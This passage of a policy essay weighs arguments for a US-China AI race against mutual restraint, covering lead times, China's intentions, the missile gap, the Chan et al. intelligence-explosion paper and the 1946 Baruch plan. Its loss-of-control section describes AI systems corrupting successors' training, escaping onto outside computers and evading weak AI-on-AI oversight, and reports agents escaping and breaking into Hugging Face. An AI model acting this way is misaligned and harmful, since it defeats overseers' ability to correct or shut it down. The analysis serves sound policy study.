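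Private investment has weakened that last point. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and companies did not need a Project to start spending. The essay's circularity is a flaw, but it shows only that Aschenbrenner failed to rule out the alternatives. Someone could accept everything Futerman says and still believe, for other reasons, that racing is the least bad choice. Settling that question requires examining the premises themselves.

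### How long a lead would last

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) work out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Capability would have to jump very suddenly. If it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see what was coming and interfere. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy several of the leader's cities is not at the leader's mercy.

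The reason to expect a jump is a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the next round. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. They quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless the world agrees to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to get through procurement and production.

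A century of progress in a decade is ten times the ordinary speed. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. This would be a large advantage in a war, but it is hard to believe it would let one nuclear power disarm another. For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was probably further behind than that in computing, and it still deterred the United States. At a hundred times the ordinary speed, the same six months would equal fifty years, roughly the gap between the armies of 1940 and 1990. So advocates of racing need to show that AI will accelerate research extremely steeply, not just that it will accelerate it.

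Six months is a realistic figure for the American lead. It is at the low end of David Sacks's estimate and well short of the one to two years Aschenbrenner wants. No such estimate is firm because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes or missiles.

Spying would shorten any lead. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The philosopher Toby Ord describes this spying in one of the 43 works on AI and nuclear history that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. He expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, so rival teams would stay close behind.

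Analysts also disagree about whether superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Some worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence with no gaps. The political scientist James Fearon argues that the enemy could frustrate such efforts with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Other critics doubt that there is a finish line. RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticizes Washington for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". A commenter in the forum discussion *China won't win the AI race* suggests that most of the geopolitical gain may come from automating industry, where China has a reasonable chance of winning and a win would be less permanent. Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even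 2041 at approximately zero and argues that people will still have to supply the judgment that guides a war.

The forecast seems much too confident, because many experts now expect AGI within a decade and a few say it is already here. But the point about war doesn't depend on the forecast. An army with far better machines still has to decide what it is fighting for and how much it will sacrifice. The United States lost in Vietnam to an enemy with far poorer technology.

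The advocates' best reply is that they don't need certainty. Earlier leads were short because everyone did research at human speed, but the first country to automate research could pull away from the rest or use its new abilities to hold them back. A government can't ignore even a one-in-ten chance of permanent domination. I think this reply is sound but limited, because it rests on a chance of domination, which a government then has to weigh against the dangers that racing creates.

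### Whether China is racing

Observers agree that Beijing has mobilized the country for AI, but they disagree about its goal. The strong form of the national framing holds only if the Chinese state is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to gain lasting dominance.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, thinks China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* describes a Chinese strategy built around long-term development and says that the companies racing to AGI are American. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He considers the story dangerous because people who believe it may make it come true.

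Rendall and colleagues mostly agree. In public, at least, China doesn't obviously talk or behave like a country trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd during a race for survival.

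The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the goal. These are company ambitions rather than a state programme, but Beijing has more power over its firms than Washington has over American ones, so an American official has some reason to treat the two as connected.

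Critics of the race story often point to who benefits from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He clearly stands to gain from this argument, but Lindsay notes that AI firms can also gain from the safety rules they call for, since rules make it harder for new competitors to enter. These motives are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

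Advocates of racing can reasonably answer the lack of public evidence by saying that a secret programme would leave little trace in speeches, and that a government that isn't racing today could start tomorrow because it already has the companies and engineers. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, they most often claim that China would race whatever the United States did. The argument needs this claim, but it is the hardest one to support because nobody has seen how China behaves when the United States holds back. A rise in Chinese spending after years of American talk about winning wouldn't settle the dispute, since advocates will say they were right about China and Ó hÉigeartaigh can say that the talk caused the rise.

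### The missile gap

American officials have overestimated a rival before. He and Heeks recall the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the 1950s, both of which proved fictional. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American forecasters expected the Soviets to have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

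By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers that could reach the United States. The real number was probably below 10. The United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This weakness in missiles was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. By about the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had built enough long-range missiles to match the American force, and the race that Americans had imagined in 1957 had become real.

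Rivals are not always weaker than they look. The Soviet test was real, and a sensible government would have responded to it, but it was a mistake to infer a crash programme from a few demonstrations and some boasting. Critics cited by He and Heeks see a similar exaggeration in accounts of Chinese AI, and one of them counts 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones. That count is several years old, though, and the number of models is weak evidence of how far the best Chinese systems trail the best American ones.

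Satellites eventually corrected the missile estimates. They can photograph data centres too, but a photograph doesn't show what the computers inside are doing, so a mistaken belief about Chinese AI could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

### What a rival's lead would threaten

A state can survive being behind in frontier AI. By most estimates, China has been behind for years. Advocates fairly answer that we can infer little about a lead in superintelligence from a lead in today's systems. But then the threat to survival depends almost entirely on the claim that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent or make a dictatorship permanent.

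States may fear each other's progress in AI long before anyone knows whether this argument is right. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer makes another less safe. Suppose one country uses AI to improve its missile defences. Its neighbour doubts that its own missiles would get through, so it builds more. The first country takes this as proof of hostile intent, and both end up more afraid even if neither wants a war.

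The dilemma would be milder if each power could tell what the other's technology was for. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, gives technical and political reasons why this is so difficult with AI. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or help design a weapon. Outsiders also find it harder to separate peaceful from military uses when private firms answer to the state, and when the civilian and military industries depend on each other.

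He uses this to explain American export controls. From the 1990s, Washington generally approved sales to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Xi Jinping drew business and the armed forces closer together, American officials found it harder to separate civilian sales from military ones. On 7 October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to all of China. They said the target was the Chinese military, but an industry expert told *The New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

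Kot warns that he studied a single case and that his scheme could exaggerate the contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China. This matters because Beijing can apply the same test to American firms. He and Heeks mention Pentagon contracts worth billions of dollars with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called for a slower pace two years later, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese analyst who read that would struggle to see Anthropic's models as purely commercial.

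The strongest defence of the premise is that a government can't stake its survival on a rival's good intentions, which may change, and so has to plan for what the rival could do. But this reasoning gives China as much reason to prevent an American lead as it gives America to prevent a Chinese one. Advocates may reply that a world led by democracies would be better than one led by the Communist Party, and many people would agree, but how China reacts depends on what its leaders fear.

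A victory might also fail to protect what the advocates value. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to prevent this. It has a good record, but it works through courts, elections and a free press, and a rushed, secret project would be shielded from all of them.

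### Whether going faster lowers the danger

Katzke and Futerman argue mainly against the idea that speed makes a country safer. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have a reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.

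They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and each undermines the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States might hide its project. This seems unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
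- China might hold back because it expects to win. But then the race is close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

Good security doesn't solve the problem either. It stops China from easily keeping up with the project through spying, but it also gives China more reason to use force.

The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A system that outclasses every army and every competing AI must have improved very quickly, which leaves little time to develop ways to control it. If those controls fail, the country that built the system faces something stronger than its own armed forces.

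No one knows how likely China would be to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries behind in an AI race regularly went to war, but such results depend heavily on who designs and plays the game. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict could start for other reasons.

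Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational government might still race, and give an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk.

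The result depends on what the government leaves out. Suppose that going ahead also carries a one-in-nine chance of a war just as disastrous as losing control. The chance of avoiding both is then 8/9 × 9/10, or 80%, which is no better than holding back. American racing could also raise the 20% risk of holding back, while an agreement that China was likely to keep could lower it below 10%. This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

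Aschenbrenner has the best reply, which is that a comfortable lead gives a country more time. Some research supports him. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better for a careful country to build it with a year's lead than for two countries to build it while nearly level.

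A country that speeds up to gain a lead gives its rival a reason to do the same, so the gap may not widen. If the American lead is the six to nine months that Sacks estimated, a six-month pause for safety research would use up most or all of it.

Even a government with a long lead might not use it to make AI safer. Futerman notes that the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb programme it was meant to beat had failed, and he doubts that officials who have come to see AI as a matter of national survival would agree to slow down. Trump has supported that doubt by repeatedly citing a long lead as a reason to keep going. Another president might choose differently, and a lead that one government wastes could still be useful to the next. But Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depends on a later decision to slow down, and he doesn't explain who would make that decision.

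### Which measures the argument supports

The argument's weaknesses undermine some of its advocates' proposals more than others. Aschenbrenner's call for better protection against theft is well founded, because a stolen model could be dangerous in anyone's hands, whether or not China is racing, and securing it threatens nobody. Futerman also accepts the need for better cybersecurity, though he thinks governments can provide it through ordinary politics.

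A secret crash programme is much harder to justify. It makes sense only if the advantage would be decisive, the rival is determined to get it, and the programme wouldn't provoke the disaster it was meant to prevent. The public evidence for a determined Chinese effort is thin, and the more decisive the advantage would be, the more reason China would have to stop the programme by force.

The case would be much stronger if American intelligence found that China was close to automating AI research and was refusing to discuss limits. Advocates object that by then it might be too late to respond. Katzke and Futerman expect more warning than that, because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres that other countries could see under construction. They admit that this could change if better algorithms made smaller data centres sufficient, or if developers learned to spread training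 across many sites.

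## The argument that AI itself threatens everyone

A country could win the AI race and still suffer the disaster that some scientists expect, because a system nobody controls is as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else. The humanity framing starts from this worry and has three premises:

1. Very advanced AI could escape human control or help someone cause harm on a massive scale.
2. The harm would not stop at borders.
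3. No state can prevent it alone.

People who accept all three usually conclude that states should agree to mutual restraint, meaning limits on themselves and their rivals. That doesn't quite follow, because countries can share a danger that no agreement would reduce. They also have to show that restraint would work and that each side could check whether the other was complying.

### Who has made the case

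In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. TIME reported that its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, often called the godfather of AI, and the heads of the three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The three executives continued building the technology after signing. That July, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI that the companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*).

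The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought Chinese scientists into the argument. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. The statement is good evidence that the humanity framing isn't just an American idea, although its signatories were scientists, not ministers.

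Campaigners have asked for very different things. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures. The employees of AI companies who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked for much less. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a programmer and blogger, later counted 1,324.

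Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training, and proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

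He committed Anthropic to the first step only. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. That is a reasonable explanation for why he didn't call for a slowdown earlier, though it is also convenient for a company that spent those years building models.

On 23 September Amodei, Altman and Bengio addressed the Security Council. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes Bengio on a threat "that none can contain alone, and that does not respect the borders we defend". Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), but he also cautioned against "doomerism".

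### How people could lose control

The first premise covers two dangers, misuse and loss of control. An example of misuse is a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen. Loss of control is harder to picture because it can happen without anyone intending it.

A paper from late September 2026 sets out how it could happen. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, number more than twenty and include Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They begin with the intelligence explosion that advocates of racing also expect. Whether automated research would speed up progress in this way depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It weighs the growth of the automated workforce against the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas:

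- If r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is above 1, progress accelerates.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If AI did all the research and r stayed in that range, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

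Those conditions are uncertain, and the estimates come from limited historical data. Training time could also slow the process, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and if the tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models, better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That is a remarkable rise, but the company is measuring its own work, and 26% is still far from full automation.

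Chan and colleagues describe how fast progress, though not enough by itself, could lead people to lose control of AI. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to recognize them. They could ask AI systems to check other AI systems, but no one has found a reliable way to do this. A system with goals its makers didn't intend could then corrupt the training of its successors, or escape onto outside computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes Bengio's 2025 admission that "scientists still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people".

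In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction, which Chan and colleagues place at the extreme end of the possible outcomes.

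The argument does not depend on a risk of extinction, since governments already accept common rules on aviation and infectious disease to prevent much smaller harms. But the size of the danger affects how much restraint is reasonable. The prospect of very expensive cyberattacks could justify inspections and shared incident reports, while stopping a whole industry would be justified only by a much worse danger or much stronger evidence.

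Some scholars think the evidence for the worst outcomes is poor. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024 and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support. Several papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

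Bareis and colleagues also explain why the usual way of measuring risk, multiplying the loss by its probability, works badly here. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance comes to eight million. Nobody has data that could show which probability is closer to the truth, which is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of extinction risk, including very low ones.

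The criticism applies less well to the account by Chan and colleagues, which doesn't depend on consciousness. A program that copies itself onto other computers because this helps it finish a task could be very hard to remove whether or not it is conscious. The review also leaves out the blogs, books and reports where much of the debate takes place, and its search was done before the incidents of 2026.

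### Distraction and self-interest

Many critics object to extinction talk on political grounds, saying it draws money, attention and regulation away from harms that AI already causes, such as the policing of vulnerable groups or society's growing dependence on a few private companies. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies legally liable for harm. Critics said the bill, which the governor vetoed, steered American debate towards speculative threats. But it is an odd example of a distraction, because it would have put new duties on the companies whose power the critics worry about.

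Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three survey experiments, in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is strong evidence against the charge as it applies to voters. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is short and a hearing on extinction may replace a hearing on policing.

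Critics also suspect that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Saying that a product could end civilization implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy, though he himself takes Amodei's worries at face value. Suspicious readers can find better evidence in the essay itself, where Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If only the leaders slowed down, their competitors would catch up, so keeping that advantage means limiting the competitors too. Chan and colleagues see a similar danger from governments, since a badly designed rule could let officials slow every company except a favourite.

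Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that "fear-based narratives" lead to bad decisions. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports his view that the biggest risk is unequal access to powerful AI, among companies and among countries. His business depends on openly available models, so he isn't neutral either.

Self-interest can't explain why everyone who signed these warnings did so. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio runs a non-profit. The two camps also want some of the same things. Chan and colleagues list the erosion of checks on power as one of their three main risks, and their first recommendation is to make companies report on their research and open it to outside auditors, which would help guard against both runaway systems and companies that become too powerful.

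### Which harms cross borders

The second premise is most convincing for pathogens. A virus released in one country can reach the rest of the world within weeks. AI could speed up the design of vaccines as well as viruses, but Chan and colleagues point out that viruses copy themselves, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

Malicious software crosses borders even faster, but defenders can use AI too and may keep up. Delangue said Hugging Face had defended itself with AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, it used a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. The attack came from an American company's agents and a Chinese model helped repel it, so it is hard to describe as a contest between nations.

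Other harms mostly affect the country where they occur. If AI puts a country's clerks out of work or helps its police watch dissidents, other countries may disapprove, but they aren't in danger themselves. Advocates often list job losses alongside bioweapons and loss of control, as Amodei does. This is fair in an essay about everything that could go wrong with AI, but job losses in one country give other countries no reason to accept limits.

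Harm that crosses borders can affect some countries much more than others. A government with well-protected networks might expect a global wave of cyberattacks to hurt it less than its rival, and might even welcome the difference. It could not reasonably expect such an advantage from a superintelligence that nobody controls. How persuasive a general finds the premise that AI threatens everyone therefore depends on which of these disasters he believes in.

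### What one country can do alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief in the industry that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. A government can solve the problem among its own companies by passing a law that binds them all, but no higher government can pass such a law for the United States and China.

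One country can reduce the risk by acting alone. Suppose that the American and Chinese programmes each carry an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the United States stops, the chance falls to 10%. That almost halves the risk for everyone, Americans included, and requires no other country's consent. The United States can't remove the remaining 10% by stopping, and the gain would disappear if China responded by hurrying so much that its own risk rose to 19%.

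Time is the tighter constraint. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research before models reach critical capability levels. The American lead is too short for that, by Sacks's estimate. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. So the third premise holds for a long slowdown, but a short one doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

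### What restraint would require

The employees who signed the July letter admit that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace (Fortune, 2026). Chan and colleagues propose research into how to verify agreements, as well as exchanges of incident reports and early warnings. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research centre where Chan works, discusses agreements to slow progress "without fear of falling behind". That fear is hard to remove because a limit that nobody can check puts whichever side keeps it at a disadvantage.

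Checking compliance with an agreement would be especially difficult in the case Chan and colleagues worry about most, where progress comes from better software running on existing computers. Satellite photographs wouldn't show that progress. Inspectors who only counted chips could miss an intelligence explosion, and to check software they would need access to work that companies and governments guard closely.

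Slowing AI development would also delay medical research. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before researchers found a cure, and a delay of a year or two would leave other families in the same position. He still thinks slowing down is worthwhile, but that is true only if researchers use the time well and the other side actually slows down too.

### A slowdown and a lead

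Amodei wants an agreement with China, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in the same essay he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against the theft of models. Eleven days later he told the Security Council that countries must put aside their differences because no nation could manage AI alone.

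His company, Anthropic, has argued for some time that democracies should lead in AI. Tarun Chhabra, who handles its national security policy, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and he presented this as his main point (Chhabra, 2025). In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei treats AI as a strategic weapon of states.

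A person can consistently fear both uncontrolled AI and Chinese dominance. Policies addressing these fears can even support each other if, as Aschenbrenner argued, a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, deliberately combines them in its recommendations. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that a longer American lead would also give Washington more leverage in negotiations. The IFP plan also proposes using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

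Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone assumes Washington would still control AI that powerful. On the first question, Chan and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, fear pre-emptive action. The second is harder for Amodei, since he warns in his own essay that companies may lose control. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony.

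Amodei warns of a danger to all humanity, but his plan would protect a bloc of democracies first. Companies in democracies would give up some speed, while China would have to accept limits and stay behind. Chinese officials would probably not see this as mutual restraint. They might if the United States offered something in return, such as looser chip controls in exchange for inspections, but American politicians who worry about the race would find that very hard to accept.

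### Whether audiences are persuaded

Some politicians have welcomed the warnings but called for a different response. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the July letter within a week. In his statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he called for mandatory rules, "especially when it comes to national security". The employees had asked for an international effort, but he argued mainly for domestic regulation.

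Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested competing messages on the American public in a survey of 2018, which they published the following year as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. All the respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else, while three others read a short news article:

- The nationalist article said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
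- The arms-race article warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and with working hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average they mildly supported both policies, and many saw no conflict between them. The articles mostly made little difference, though the arms-race article reduced support for military investment.

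The two articles also quoted different men, so respondents may have been reacting to Musk and Hawking, and the result doesn't establish that fear of war persuades people better than an appeal to humanity. The experiment also didn't fully test the humanity framing, because every article was about an arms race and none presented AI itself as the danger. It took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, when few Americans had used anything like today's systems.

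Newer surveys suggest that Americans are willing to trade some speed for safety. In a 2025 Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to outcompete China, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. But the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular for other reasons, so the answers don't show how many people fear losing control of AI.

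Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans are. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and people who like AI products can still want limits on superintelligence. Chinese leaders also don't have to win elections, so their willingness to accept limits probably depends less on such polls than on what scientists like Yao tell them.

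## When great powers agreed on a common threat and when they did not

Scientists gave governments similar warnings long before powerful AI existed. In the 1940s physicists told them that atomic bombs could destroy civilization, and in the 1960s biologists told them that germ weapons could start unstoppable epidemics. The great powers responded to the physicists with an arms race and to the biologists with a treaty. The arms race is more puzzling because, as Deudney (2024) points out, a handful of great powers mobilized rapidly to build nuclear weapons even though a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct.

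Nathan Sears, the political scientist who blamed great-power rivalry for most failures of this kind, tried to explain the pattern in his doctoral dissertation. He finished it shortly before his death in March 2023.

### Fear of the threat and fear of the rival

Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes a threat to all humanity and proposes extraordinary measures that could avert it, but states don't do enough to reduce the danger. According to the dissertation's abstract, the humanity framing and the national framing compete for the attention of the great powers. An appeal on behalf of humanity fails when leaders fear a rival more than the threat.

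The abstract names three conditions that decide which fear wins. It only lists them, but the reasoning behind each is fairly easy to reconstruct:

- The stability of the distribution of power. A state that expects a rival to overtake it will hesitate to give up any weapon that might prevent this, whereas two states that expect to stay level can more easily agree to hold still.
- The power and interests of domestic actors. Scientists may ask for restraint while generals or companies ask for the weapon, and the government tends to listen to whichever group it depends on.
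- The beliefs of political leaders. A president who thinks a technology could end civilization will accept a worse bargain than one who thinks it is just a bigger bomb.

Nathan Sears sorted his cases by whether the great powers came to agree on the threat, according to Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew him (Belfield 2023, *Nathan Sears*). Cases of agreement included nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, while cases without agreement included the international control of atomic energy, climate change and AI. Sears studied three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

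### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

The physicist Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which *A Brief History of Existential Risk* calls arguably the first discussion of the existential risk from atomic weapons. He feared such weapons, but in 1939 he helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb because he also feared that Germany would build one. By the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard was trying to restrain the programme he had helped to start.

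Other scientists had tried earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach Stalin about international control before the bomb was ready. They chose to keep the bomb secret and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking information to the Russians. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The next month Szilard collected about seventy signatures for a petition to President Truman, but the army held it back and Truman never saw it.

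After the war, governments did take up the idea. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. In March an American group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) notes that the report described the bomb as a "means of destruction hitherto unknown". The group didn't think inspectors could reliably tell whether a national plant was making fuel or bombs, so it proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. If a country seized the authority's plants, the others would have about a year's warning before it had a bomb.

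Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick [the living] and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the system of control was working.

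Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then work out the details of control. The Soviet government objected to Baruch's plan on several grounds:

- The United States would keep its monopoly during the transition, and its scientists would still know how to build a bomb afterwards.
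- The authority would probably have a majority friendly to Washington, and it would control part of the Soviet economy.
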